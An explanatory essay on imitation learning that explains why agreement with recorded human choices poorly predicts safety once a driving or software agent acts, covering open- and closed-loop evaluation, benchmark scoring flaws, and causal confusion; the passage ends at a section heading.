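# Why agreement with observed human choices poorly predicts safety once an agent acts

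## What agreement with human choices measures

Imitation learning methods train a machine to perform a skill using records of people, or other competent agents, performing it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, list uses in robotics, driving, video games, healthcare and text generation. Developers often judge the result by an agreement score, which measures how often, or how closely, the machine's predicted actions match the actions people took in recorded situations.

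Suppose an agent matches the human on 99 of 100 recorded decisions, and someone proposes letting it act alone on tasks of 100 decisions each. None of the agent's decisions took effect in the recorded cases, and nobody measured what would have happened if they had, so the agreement rate alone is not enough to determine how much autonomy is justified.

### The vocabulary, with a car as the example

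The state is everything about the present moment that affects what happens next, including the car's position, heading and speed, the bend ahead, and the van at the kerb. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the smallest set of variables that, together with future control inputs, determines how the system will evolve. An agent usually has only an observation of the state, such as a camera image. An action is what the driver does at that moment, which here is choosing a steering angle. A policy is the rule an agent or person uses to choose an action from what they observe. The horizon, T, is the number of decisions in one task or trip. In the running example T is 100, or ten seconds of driving at ten steering decisions a second.

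A demonstration records the situations someone faced while doing a task and the action they took in each. Behaviour cloning trains a policy on demonstrations by supervised learning, with the situation as the input and the human's action as the label. The developer collects demonstrations, chooses a type of model and a loss (a number for the gap between predicted and demonstrated actions), and adjusts the model until the loss is small. One reason to use demonstrations, as Gammelli and colleagues explain, is that showing a task can be easier and safer than writing a reward function for it or letting a robot explore by trial and error.

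An agreement score is usually the training loss, or a close variant of it, computed on recordings held back from training. Training and testing therefore both measure how closely the agent matches the human, and a flaw in that measure goes undetected in both.

### Two quantities

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) supplies notation that helps separate agreement with human choices from safety once the agent acts. The agent's policy is π and the human's is π\*. C(s, a) is the immediate cost, from 0 to 1, of taking action a in state s. Cost here means harm, as the evaluator defines it.

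| | Average disagreement | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Decisions on which the agent's action differs from the human's | The cost of the agent's actions |
| Over which situations | Those that the human's policy produces | Those that the agent's policy produces |
| Formula | ε = (1/T) Σ Pr[π(s) ≠ π\*(s)], summed over the T steps of a human trip | J(π) = Σ E[C(s, π(s))], summed over the T steps of an agent trip |
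| Running example | 0.01 | Unknown |
| How to obtain it | Score the agent on a recording | Let the agent act, and observe |

The formulas differ in scale because ε is an average per decision and J is a total per task. Dividing J by 100 would remove this difference but not the others.

A score that counts matches with human choices gives every mismatch the same weight, whether or not it does harm. If a driver passes a parked van with a metre to spare and the agent would have left a metre and a half, that counts as much as failing to brake for a child. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey, notes that metrics computed on recordings often penalise valid alternatives like the wider gap. An agent can also match the human perfectly and still be dangerous, for example by copying a driver who tailgates, because nothing guarantees that the human policy's own expected harm,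 J(π\*), is small. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) stresses that its analysis allows the expert to be any policy, good or bad. Developers settle for matching because they often cannot observe the harm itself. Ross and colleagues assume this difficulty, so they minimise a substitute loss and try to prove that it limits the real one.

The other difference is that the evaluator measures agreement on camera images that resulted from the human's steering. Once the agent steers, its own actions determine which images it sees, and the mix of situations can change. This is covariate shift, a difference between the situations in the training or test data and those the agent meets in use. If the system's dynamics are unknown and complex, as Ross and colleagues assume, the only way to sample the agent's situations is to run the agent.

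*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to isolating this second difference. It studied turns at junctions in AlpaSim, a photorealistic simulator whose scenes come from real driving recordings. The test was whether the point two seconds ahead on the path planned by one driving model, garage, stayed inside a one-metre corridor around the path the human had driven. When garage planned from the recorded positions of the human's car, its plan left the corridor on 2 to 3% of the frames inside a junction. The share rose to 12% when garage drove on from positions it had reached by itself. The model and the corridor were the same in both cases, but the situations differed. Both percentages measure closeness to the human's path, not harm.

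An evaluation can fix one of these differences without fixing the other. NAVSIM, the main benchmark developers now use to compare end-to-end driving models (single trained systems that turn sensor data into a driving plan), scores a four-second plan by simulating its consequences instead of measuring its distance from the human's path. This brings the evaluation closer to measuring harm, but, as Gao and colleagues point out, every state it tests is one that the human driver reached, or a view rendered close to one. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a training method that Ross and colleagues introduced, fixes the other difference. The learned policy produces the situations, and the expert labels each one with the action the expert would have taken. Comparing the agent's actions with those labels tests it in its own situations, but still measures disagreement rather than harm.

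### One lane-keeping sequence, scored twice

Open-loop (or offline) evaluation scores an agent's predictions on recorded data, where its actions never take effect. Closed-loop evaluation lets the actions take effect, in simulation or in the world, so they shape what the agent observes next. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chip maker NVIDIA trained a neural network to turn the image from one forward-facing camera into a steering command. They also built a simulator from ordinary recorded drives for closed-loop evaluation.

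Open-loop evaluation scores a driving network against a recording of a person keeping to a lane. At each frame, the network returns a steering command, and the evaluator records the gap between that command and the driver's. The network's command does not steer the car, so the next frame shows the view from wherever the driver had steered. However bad a command is, the network's next input still comes from the human's path.

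The simulator that Bojarski and colleagues describe can use the same recording to test the network's steering. A mathematical model of the vehicle's motion calculates where the network's first command would put the car. The simulator then shifts and rotates the next recorded frame to approximate the view from that position. The network steers from the altered view, and the cycle repeats. If the car strays more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator counts a virtual human intervention and puts the car back on the recorded course.

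A hypothetical example shows how much open-loop and closed-loop results can differ. Suppose a sequence lasts 100 frames at ten frames a second, and each of the network's commands moves the car 2 cm further to the right than the driver's would. If the evaluator counts anything within 5 cm as a match, all 100 commands match in the open-loop test. In the closed loop, the displacements add up unless the network steers back when the view begins to shift. Without that correction, the car is a metre off centre after 50 frames, and the simulator intervenes on the next frame. Bojarski and colleagues deducted six seconds for each intervention and reported the remaining share of the time as "autonomy". One intervention in ten seconds gives 1 − 6/10, or 40%.

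A network that did steer back would also score 100 out of 100 in the open loop, but might need no intervention. Testing on the recording cannot distinguish the two networks, because every frame shows the car where the driver took it.

In open-loop replay, the log also fixes how far the car gets along the route. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, notes that the test therefore cannot capture a trade-off between making progress and driving safely. For example, an agent that would hesitate for a minute at a merge still moves through it at the recorded pace.

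Tests can be closed-loop to different degrees. The NVIDIA simulator lets the network's steering change the car's own viewpoint, but other vehicles in the video repeat their recorded movements. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes a benchmark with a similar limit, in which the simulator generates new observations for the tested car while the surrounding traffic follows recorded trajectories without reacting to it. Evaluators should therefore ask which parts of a closed-loop test respond to the agent.

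### Why people use agreement scores anyway

Recorded driving makes it easy to test a model on a large amount of data. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) count 108,000 test images in one hour of simulated driving with three cameras at ten frames a second. The largest public collection of urban driving at the time held 10,000 hours. Anyone with the files can score a new model on them, whereas they describe deploying a fleet of cars as impractical for the vast majority of researchers. Researchers could also take the procedure directly from computer vision, where the standard test of an algorithm is its error on a fixed set of labelled images.

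Repeatability matters as much. In an open-loop test every model gets the same frames, so two laboratories can compare results. A closed-loop result also depends on the vehicle controller, the simulator's physics and chance events during the run. An open-loop test also puts nobody at risk, since no action takes effect. Closed-loop testing on real roads is dangerous, so developers want some evidence before they let an agent drive. NVIDIA's engineers put their network on public roads after it had done well in the simulator. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a study of one closed-loop driving benchmark, therefore overstates the danger's effect when it says that safety confines closed-loop evaluation to simulation. Shadow mode, in which an agent runs beside a human driver without control, gathers the same kind of evidence as an open-loop test, but in live traffic and at the same low risk.

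Agreement is still worth computing because it can help decide which of many candidate models deserves an expensive closed-loop trial. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) reports that one team used a form of average prediction error to choose its models for closed-loop testing. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends keeping open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators, not as final evidence of driving quality. That seems right, but it leaves open what the final evidence should be.

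### From ALVINN to software agents

The gap between the two quantities is nearly as old as the method. Pomerleau's 1988 paper *ALVINN* described a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version learned from 1,200 artificial road images, each labelled with a computed correct direction rather than a person's steering. On new artificial images, it came within two steps of the correct curvature, on a 45-step scale, about 90% of the time. The network also drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

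The same paper discussed future training on a human driver and identified the main difficulty as the need for examples of recovery as well as accurate driving. By 1991 Pomerleau had trained a network this way, as reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The network learned from a person's steering in about five minutes, then drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. A person who keeps to the middle of the road never demonstrates how to get back there, so Pomerleau's software shifted each camera image sideways to make 14 more, in steps of 25 cm, and adjusted the steering label on each to bring the van back to the middle.

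NVIDIA's 2016 system learned from about 72 hours of human driving and used a far larger network, but it still needed the same technique. Its engineers wrote that without training images of the car off centre and at an angle, it would "slowly drift off the road". With those images, the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. That 98% is a closed-loop figure, measured while the system was steering, so it isn't comparable to the 99 out of 100 in the running example, which measures agreement with human choices.

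*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) describes open-loop behaviour cloning from logged human driving as the most common way to train an end-to-end policy. Some developers have moved part of the training into the closed loop. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes a steering policy for a driver-assistance product that trains in a simulator built from real human driving, so it experiences the results of its own actions before it is used on a road. The gap between scores on recorded driving and closed-loop performance still persists in the newest models. Gao and colleagues found that four models with scores close to the recorded human driver's on NAVSIM produced successful plans for 86 to 95% of its turns. The same four completed between 9 and 68% of the turns across three closed-loop simulators, even though the rule for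 success was more lenient.

Cars are the best-documented case, but not the only one. Foster and colleagues treat the training of language models, which produce text one piece at a time, as a form of imitation learning in which the text so far is the state and the next piece is the action. A software agent built on such a model fits this description closely, because each command it runs changes the files and error messages it must use to choose the next one, much as turning the wheel changes the next camera image. An open-loop test of that agent would replay a person's recorded session and compare the agent's command with the person's at each step, restoring the person's files after each one.

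### When the first quantity limits the second

The agreement score gives an upper bound on how much more harm an agent will do than a human, on average, when its decisions don't affect the situations it faces later. For example, an agent sorting 100 unrelated letters by postcode faces the same situations as a human would, because misreading one letter does not change the next. A 1% disagreement rate then means one mismatch per 100 letters on average. Since a single decision can do at most 1 unit of harm, the agent's expected harm exceeds the human's by at most 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit, the harm from one badly misrouted letter.

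A trip of 100 steering decisions lacks that independence, because a mismatch on the first decision can alter the 99 situations that follow. The calculation for the letters therefore fails for the trip, and a higher agreement score does not by itself fix it. Low disagreement in the human's situations puts an upper limit on harm in the agent's own situations only under certain conditions. These depend partly on whether the agent responds to what caused the human's choices or to something that merely accompanied them, and partly on how fast errors grow once the agent acts.

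## Checking what the agreement score counts

An evaluator should check the agreement score itself before asking how an agent's errors might grow, because a careful agent and one that has learned almost nothing can both match the human choice 99 times in 100. Most of the checks need only the recordings and the program that scores them. Much of the evidence comes from software agents, which operate websites, phones and desktop programs by clicking and typing. Researchers have scored many of these agents both offline and in online, closed-loop tests on working software.

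### What a trivial predictor would score

The simplest baseline for an agreement score is a predictor that always gives the most common action. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentNetBench, an offline test made from recordings of people using desktop computers. Ordinary clicks make up 67% of its actions, so a program that always answers "click" names the right kind of action 67% of the time without looking at the screen. That program would still score low on AgentNetBench, because a click must also land inside a box around the right target.

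Many benchmarks also report the weaker score, for the type of action alone. *UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the general-purpose model GPT-4o on AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks. In the easier setting, where each step comes with a written description of the required action, GPT-4o chose the right type of action on 74.3% of steps. Its score for finding the right place on the screen was zero, and it got 19.4% of steps entirely right.

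If the agent agrees with the human at rate a, and the trivial predictor agrees with the human at rate b, then (a − b)/(1 − b) is the net share of the trivial predictor's mismatches that the agent has removed. In the running example, a is 0.99. If b is 0.67, the fraction is 0.97, which is good. If the human did the same thing on 99% of decisions, b is also 0.99 and the fraction is 0. If the human did the same thing on 99.9% of decisions, the fraction is −9, because the agent makes ten mismatches per 1,000 decisions and the trivial predictor makes one.

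Other trivial predictors can be harder to beat. In a desktop recording, the pointer may already be on the button when the click happens, so a program could score well by clicking wherever the pointer is. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues pair each click with a screenshot from before the mouse began to move. In driving, a program could similarly score well by repeating the last steering command, a shortcut that trained agents can learn too.

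Online scores need a baseline as well. Developers had reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a test on live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that made one Google search and opened a result. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks and 22% of 100 tasks from their own, harder benchmark.

### Decisions left out or averaged away

Scoring programs often skip some decisions, which can be important ones. *Bel* (2026), which presents a way to improve screen-operating agents without retraining them, describes a scoring script from an earlier project, GUI-R1. The script ignores every step where the right answer has neither a click target nor any text. This excludes stopping, waiting, going back and declaring a task impossible, and it removed 888 steps for one model. The script also ignores the name of the action, so a step counts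 as correct if the agent declares the task finished but gives a point near the button it should have clicked. Yet the same script failed to extract any action from 17 to 43% of another model's answers, depending on the test set, mostly because of their formatting.

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) counts only steps where the predicted action is in both the benchmark's list of actions and the model's, which makes comparisons between models fairer. A working agent would still face the excluded steps, so it matters how many there were.

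Even when the agreement score includes every decision, rare decisions barely affect it. Suppose a recording holds 100,000 driving decisions and 1 in 1,000 is critical, such as braking for someone in the road. An agent that is wrong on all 100 critical decisions and matches the driver on the other 99,900 scores 99.9%. If critical decisions fall at random, the chance that a trip of 100 decisions includes at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, so this agent makes a critical error on nearly one trip in ten. Another agent might handle every critical decision correctly but choose a slightly different, equally safe lane position on 1,000 others. It scores 99.0%, so anyone choosing between the two by agreement would pick the first agent.

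Each of AgentNetBench's 100 tasks ends with a decision to stop, and these decisions make up about 8% of the actions. Aguvis-7B got none of them right and still averaged 52.4% over all steps. OpenCUA-7B, one of the models that Wang and colleagues trained, averaged 75.2% but stopped correctly only 44.3% of the time. OpenAI's computer-use agent had a lower average, 73.1%, but stopped correctly 80.0% of the time. For someone leaving an agent unattended with a mailbox, stopping correctly may matter more than the two-point difference in average.

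The method of averaging also affects how much an error counts. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) finds that researchers mostly average within each task first and then across tasks. One wrong step then lowers the score for a five-step task by 20 points but the score for a fifty-step task by only 2, so an error in a long task counts for less.

### How severe the disagreements are

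An agreement score that measures the size of each mismatch, rather than just counting mismatches, still does not show how much harm each would do. A path three metres to the left of the driver's is a harmless choice of lane on an empty dual carriageway, but would cause a collision if a lorry were alongside. Some driving metrics weight errors to allow for this, but a plain average does not. Sager and colleagues likewise point out that, in software, one wrong step in a long task can do serious damage while hardly changing a step-level score.

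Grading disagreements by how much harm they could do can change the limit on harm that an agreement score implies. For the agent sorting 100 unrelated letters, 1% disagreement limited the extra harm to 1 unit, assuming every mismatch could do the maximum harm. Suppose someone examines the mismatches and finds that a tenth of them could do 1 unit of harm each and the rest no more than 0.01. The limit for 100 letters becomes 100 × (0.001 × 1 + 0.009 × 0.01), or about 0.11 units. The agreement score is still 99%, but the limit is about a ninth of what it was. As before, this calculation holds only if one decision doesn't affect the next.

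Someone has to decide what counts as severe before seeing the results. *RealGUINoise* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on cluttered or disrupted interfaces, gives annotators a list of unsafe actions and consequences for each task. They label a run unsafe if anything on the list occurred at any point, even if the agent completed the task. An evaluator could check offline mismatches against a similar list of unsafe actions. Sager and colleagues describe a "safeguard rate", which measures how accurately an agent recognises sensitive actions, such as deletions, and asks the user before taking them.

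### When several actions were right

An agreement score can also be too low. *Act2Intention* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, acknowledges that its step score may count an agent as wrong for using the phone's back button when the person used the app's own back button.

Counting valid alternatives as errors can lower some agents' scores more than others', so a worse agent can score higher than a better one. *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives a small example with three possible actions at one decision: the one the person took, another that works equally well, and one that fails. A first policy takes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and a second with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The second policy agrees with the person twice as often, so a developer who trained for agreement would count a change from the first to the second as progress, even though the chance of a valid action falls from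 0.9 to 0.5.

Correcting the answer key can change real scores substantially. Qwen3-VL-235B's step success rose from 61.2% on AndroidControl to 76.5% on *AndroidControl-Curated* (2025), a cleaned-up version, without any change to the model. The corrections also reversed the order of two other models, because Magma-R1 gained 17.7 points and Infi-GUI-R1 gained 11.7.

Benchmark designers have several ways to allow for alternative correct actions. AgentNetBench's annotators list more than one correct action where they see several. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on phone requests from older adults, compares agents with a graph of the task drawn from human demonstrations, and the graph can include more than one route. The most direct method is in *Beyond Binary* (2026), where three annotators judge each candidate action. If they disagree, the researchers replay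 the action in a phone emulator and label it by what happens on the screen. The label then depends on the action's effect rather than on what a person did, which is closer to what the reader needs to know.

### Offline and online scores for the same agents

Sager and colleagues cite an agent whose success rate rose from 12% offline to 36% online, because the offline test counted valid alternative routes as failures. The agent is SeeAct, which Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) tested on 90 website tasks in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, using GPT-4V, a model that reads images as well as text. Their paper's table gives slightly different figures and shows that the 12% score was already lenient, since it allows one mismatch per task.

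| Agent | Tasks completed online | Offline, one mismatch allowed | Offline, every step matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 37.8% | 12.2% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4 | 13.3% | 12.2% | 1.1% |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 8.9% | 24.4% | 4.4% |

FLAN-T5-XL is a smaller model trained on demonstrations from the same benchmark. With one mismatch allowed, its offline score is twice SeeAct's, yet online it completed only 8 of the 90 tasks, while SeeAct completed 34. This is probably because FLAN-T5-XL had learned the demonstrated routes and could not recover once it left them. Since the offline score underrated SeeAct and overrated FLAN-T5-XL, no single correction would fix both scores.

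None of this makes SeeAct safe. Zheng and colleagues noticed that web agents could produce harmful actions, so they checked every action before it took effect. They also used only tasks that needed no login. The 37.8% measures how often SeeAct completed a task under close supervision.

The strict offline rate, which requires every step to match the recording, is a lower bound on true success, as Sager and colleagues call it, only while the recorded route still works. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, the collection behind the SeeAct tests, and found that 47% were no longer possible or had an outdated reference route. An agent that reproduced an outdated route perfectly would match the recording but fail on the live site.

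Agents can also score higher online because they can recover from mistakes. On popular Chinese phone apps, Zeng and colleagues found that the model UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 29.3% of tasks offline and 38.9% online. They explain that an agent can go back and correct a wrong step online, whereas one wrong step offline fails the task. Their own 72-billion-parameter model scored 47.4% offline and 54.1% online, but that comparison is weaker because the online version had extra training by trial and error. For both models, the online test used only 86 of the 109 offline tasks.

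AgentNetBench removes some of the bias by counting any of several actions as correct at each step, and its scores rise with online success. Wang and colleagues compared these scores with results on OSWorld-Verified, a set of tasks on a working Ubuntu desktop, with a limit of 15 steps per task.

| Model | Offline step success | Online task success, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |
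| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |

These models are from 2025, so the figures are useful for comparing the two measures but not for judging what agents can do now. The relation is positive but far from proportional. Between the second and third rows, the offline score rises by six points while online success rises sixfold. The agent with the best offline score, 79.1%, failed seven in ten online tasks. The two OpenCUA models had an advantage offline because they trained on recordings from the same collection as the test.

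Wang and colleagues expect offline and online scores to agree when the step limit is low, because the offline test measures the agent's first choice at each step and a short run leaves little time to correct a bad one. With more steps, the ability to notice mistakes and to stop in time matters more. At 15 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 31.2% of the tasks and OpenCUA-32B 29.7%. At 50 steps, they completed 43.9% and 34.1%, so the gap grew from 1.5 points to 9.8. The relation between offline and online scores is therefore reasonable evidence for ranking agents on short tasks, but weak evidence about tasks of 100 decisions, as in the running example.

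*UI-S1* (2025) suggests that another part of the problem is the history an offline test supplies. At each step, the agent usually sees what the person did at earlier steps, not what it would have done itself. *UI-S1* introduces a test that keeps the agent's own earlier outputs in the history, and compares scores on it with success on AndroidWorld, an online phone benchmark. Those scores accounted for 93% of the variation in online success (R² = 0.934), compared with 47% for ordinary step scores on AndroidControl (R² = 0.470).

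### Whether the human choices deserve matching

An agreement score treats the person's action as the right answer, so it is wrong wherever the person made a mistake. Suppose the person in the running example made 10 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. An agent that matches 990 of those decisions may have disagreed only with the 10 mistakes and got everything right, or it may have copied all 10 and added 10 of its own. The score is 99% in both cases, but the true error rate is 0% in the first and 2% in the second.

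Recordings contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues stopped requiring flawless demonstrations because they wanted agents to learn to detect and correct errors. They used a language model to flag wrong or redundant steps, and reviewed the AgentNetBench tasks by hand to remove redundant actions. They also warn that their annotators may not have known the most efficient way to do a task. Labels that describe the situation can be wrong too. *See, Think, Act* (2025), which tests agents on the on/off switches in phone and computer interfaces, checked 200 of its examples by hand and found the recorded switch state correct in 91%.

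Giving the same situations to several people separately is the best way to find out how much agreement is possible. *ComponentBench* (2026) had two more annotators repeat 278 short interface tasks that one person had already recorded. The number of steps matched exactly in 71 to 84% of cases. Identical routes have the same number of steps, so no two people can have taken the same route more often than that. Each annotator used about 1.05 times as many actions as the others, whereas agents used 1.27 to 3.02 times as many on the tasks they solved. *ComponentBench* sensibly describes its recordings as practical references, not the best possible ones.

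If two people agree on 90% of decisions, an agent that agrees with one of them on 99% is suspicious. It may have learned that person's habits, or the recording may reveal the answer, as when the pointer is already on the button. If the two people agree on 99.9% of decisions, an agent at 99% disagrees ten times as often as a second person would.

Records of people approving an agent's requests need particular care because approving takes one click and refusing usually takes some thought. If users approve 95% of requests, a program that approves everything scores 95% on agreement. Users will have thought about some of those approvals and given others while clearing their tenth prompt in a minute. An evaluator can check for careless approvals by asking careful reviewers to judge a sample again, or by inserting requests that users ought to refuse and counting how many they approve. A developer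 that publishes its users' approval rate should also publish the error rate from such a check.

### The breakdown to ask for

*See, Think, Act* offers a simple example of how to report agreement. When a user asks for a switch to be on, the agent should click it if it is off and leave it alone if it is already on. The benchmark reports the match rate for each case as well as overall. An agent that always clicks gets the type of action right every time the switch is off and never when it is already on, but the average alone would not show this.

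The same approach works for any agreement score. The table below uses invented figures for a software agent that matches the person on 99% of 10,000 decisions.

| Kind of decision | Number | "Click" would match | Two people agree | Agent matches | Mismatches that were acceptable | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steps | 9,790 | 70% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 55 of 60 | 0 |
| Stop when the task is done | 200 | 0% | 95% | 85% | 10 of 30 | 2 |
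| Ask before a payment or deletion | 10 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 of 10 | 10 |
| All | 10,000 | 69% | 99.4% | 99% | 65 of 100 | 12 |

On ordinary steps, this agent matches the person's choices about as often as another person would. Most of its mismatches are harmless, but some are not, so it should not have access to a bank account.

The number of decisions behind each percentage matters as much as the percentage itself. Even if the agent had been right on all ten requests for permission, its true error rate on such requests could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, because an agent that is right 74% of the time gets ten in a row right about once in twenty attempts. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 critical decisions without a mistake, and they must come from separate events, not successive moments of the same one. If one decision in 1,000 is critical,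 that requires about 300,000 recorded decisions, unless the evaluator searches specifically for critical cases.

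## Testing whether the agent responds to the right causes

An agent can match the human's choices, even on critical decisions, and still act for the wrong reasons. Causal confusion, or causal misidentification, means predicting human actions from something that accompanies them but does not cause them. Such predictions stay accurate while a human is acting but can fail as soon as the agent takes over.

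### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two networks of the same design learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A's images show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. Network B's images show only the road. Both reach a low training loss, but only B drives well, because A has learned to brake when the light is on.

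To see how high A could score, suppose 10,000 recorded decisions include 50 encounters with a pedestrian, each lasting 20 decisions. The driver brakes whenever a pedestrian is in the road, and the light in each image shows whether the driver was braking at the previous decision.

| What the image shows | Decisions | What the driver does | "Brake for a pedestrian" | "Brake if the light is on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
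| No pedestrian, light off | 8,950 | Drives on | Matches | Matches |
| Pedestrian, light off | 50 | Starts braking | Matches | Does not match |
| Pedestrian, light on | 950 | Keeps braking | Matches | Matches |
| No pedestrian, light on | 50 | Releases the brake | Matches | Does not match |

The light rule matches the driver on 9,900 of 10,000 decisions, or 99%, the same score as the agent in the running example. But when this rule controls the car, the light is off at the start, so the car doesn't brake and the light stays off. As a result, the car brakes for none of the 50 pedestrians.

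The state of the road and the driver's action one moment earlier influence everything in the present image, including whether the light is on and whether a pedestrian is still in front of the car. Only the pedestrian influences what the driver does next. The light is a nuisance variable, which has no effect on the driver's next action but correlates with it because both depend on that earlier moment.

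In causal notation, p(action | observation) is how often the driver takes an action at recorded moments with a given observation, and p(action | do(observation)) is how often the driver would take it if someone set the observation from outside. In the table, the driver brakes on 950 of the 1,000 decisions with the light on, so p(brake | light on) is 95%. If a mechanic turned the light on at random moments, the driver would ignore it, so p(brake | do(light on)) is 10%, the same as the braking rate in the whole recording.

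An agent in control needs the interventional probability, because its own actions now set the light. De Haan and colleagues treat any change in the agent's situations as this kind of intervention. They prove, under mild assumptions, that a model with the right interventional probabilities for every observation must also have the right causes.

A network can learn the first probability perfectly but get the second wrong. In the table, only 100 decisions distinguish the two rules. If the camera had captured each image just after the driver moved the pedal, the light and the brake would always agree, and both rules would match all 10,000 decisions. No amount of such data would determine what the network does when a pedestrian appears and the light is off. Testing on held-out human data would expose a network that had memorised its training images, but it would not reveal this problem, because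 a human controls the light in those recordings too and it predicts braking just as well.

Better statistical analysis of the recorded choices may not identify their causes. The PC algorithm, a standard method for finding causes in passive data, tests whether a variable still carries information about the action once the past is known. De Haan and colleagues tried it on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Given the past, the two true causes carried 0.013 and 0.019 bits of information about the action, and the nuisance variable carried 0.027. All three would have been rejected as causes. The method fails because the past almost completely determines the present state in this task, as it often does in imitation learning.

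### More information, worse performance

De Haan and colleagues then added a nuisance variable, the previous action, to MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning, not people. One version of each agent received the previous action as an extra input, which in the games was a number drawn on the screen. The other version received random noise instead in MountainCar and Hopper, and the original images in the games. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

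All the agents reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. With enough demonstrations, the agents without the extra input approached the demonstrator's performance. The agents with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the agent that could read the previous action had lower validation loss but earned less reward, so a developer who chose the agent that best matched the demonstrations would have picked the worse player.

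These nuisance variables were added artificially, but earlier driving research had found a similar result without adding any. Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's own navigation system as the demonstrator. The networks received a front camera view and an overhead view, and some overhead views also showed the car's recent positions. If a car got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over, and this counted as an intervention.

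| Overhead view | Car's history shown | Perplexity on held-out data | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel at the top | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Direction of travel at the top | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| North at the top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |
| North at the top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |

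The paper defines perplexity as a negative log-likelihood, so lower values mean better prediction. If the logarithm is natural, 0.834 corresponds to giving the demonstrator's action a typical probability of 43%, and 0.989 to 37%. The network with history therefore predicted better but drove only about half as far between interventions. The same reversal appears with north at the top.

The original table gives no unit for distance, and neither do de Haan and colleagues, who reproduce its first two rows. The unit may be metres, since the other rates are per 100 metres. However, 1.30 interventions per 100 metres is a simple average of one every 77 metres, while the table lists 269. Averaging each run separately could explain the difference, but it is safer to use the distances to compare networks than to measure how far each one drove.

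Wang and colleagues attribute the result to behaviour cloning's tendency to overfit the demonstrator's data, while de Haan and colleagues attribute it to causal confusion. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, because neither group tested what the network was using the history for.

### Copying the last action

One likely use of past observations is to infer the driver's last action and repeat it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a car waiting at a red light. The driver brakes at every step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only once, when the light changes. When that policy controls the car, it repeats its own braking and never drives off.

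Over a trip of 100 decisions, a policy that repeats the driver's previous action matches the driver on 99 if the driver changes action once and 95 if there are five changes, so it is one of the trivial predictors an agent has to beat.

Wen and colleagues expect an agent to copy past actions when the demonstrator's actions change slowly and the agent can recover past actions from its inputs. Two successive camera frames may be enough to recover them, because together they show how the car is moving. To look for copying, they trained agents on six simulated robot tasks and measured how well a small network could predict each agent's next action from its previous nine. The agents were more predictable than their demonstrators on all six tasks. On Hopper, the error in predicting the agent was about an eighth of the error in predicting the demonstrator. The more an agent's predictability exceeded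 the demonstrator's, the less reward it tended to earn, and some agents on another task never started moving.

In earlier work, adding history improved prediction of held-out demonstrations, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the failures. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) makes the same point and describes copying agents that brake late for a pedestrian or not at all. However, *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that agents can benefit from history overall while still losing some performance to copying.

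### Planning a path without seeing the road

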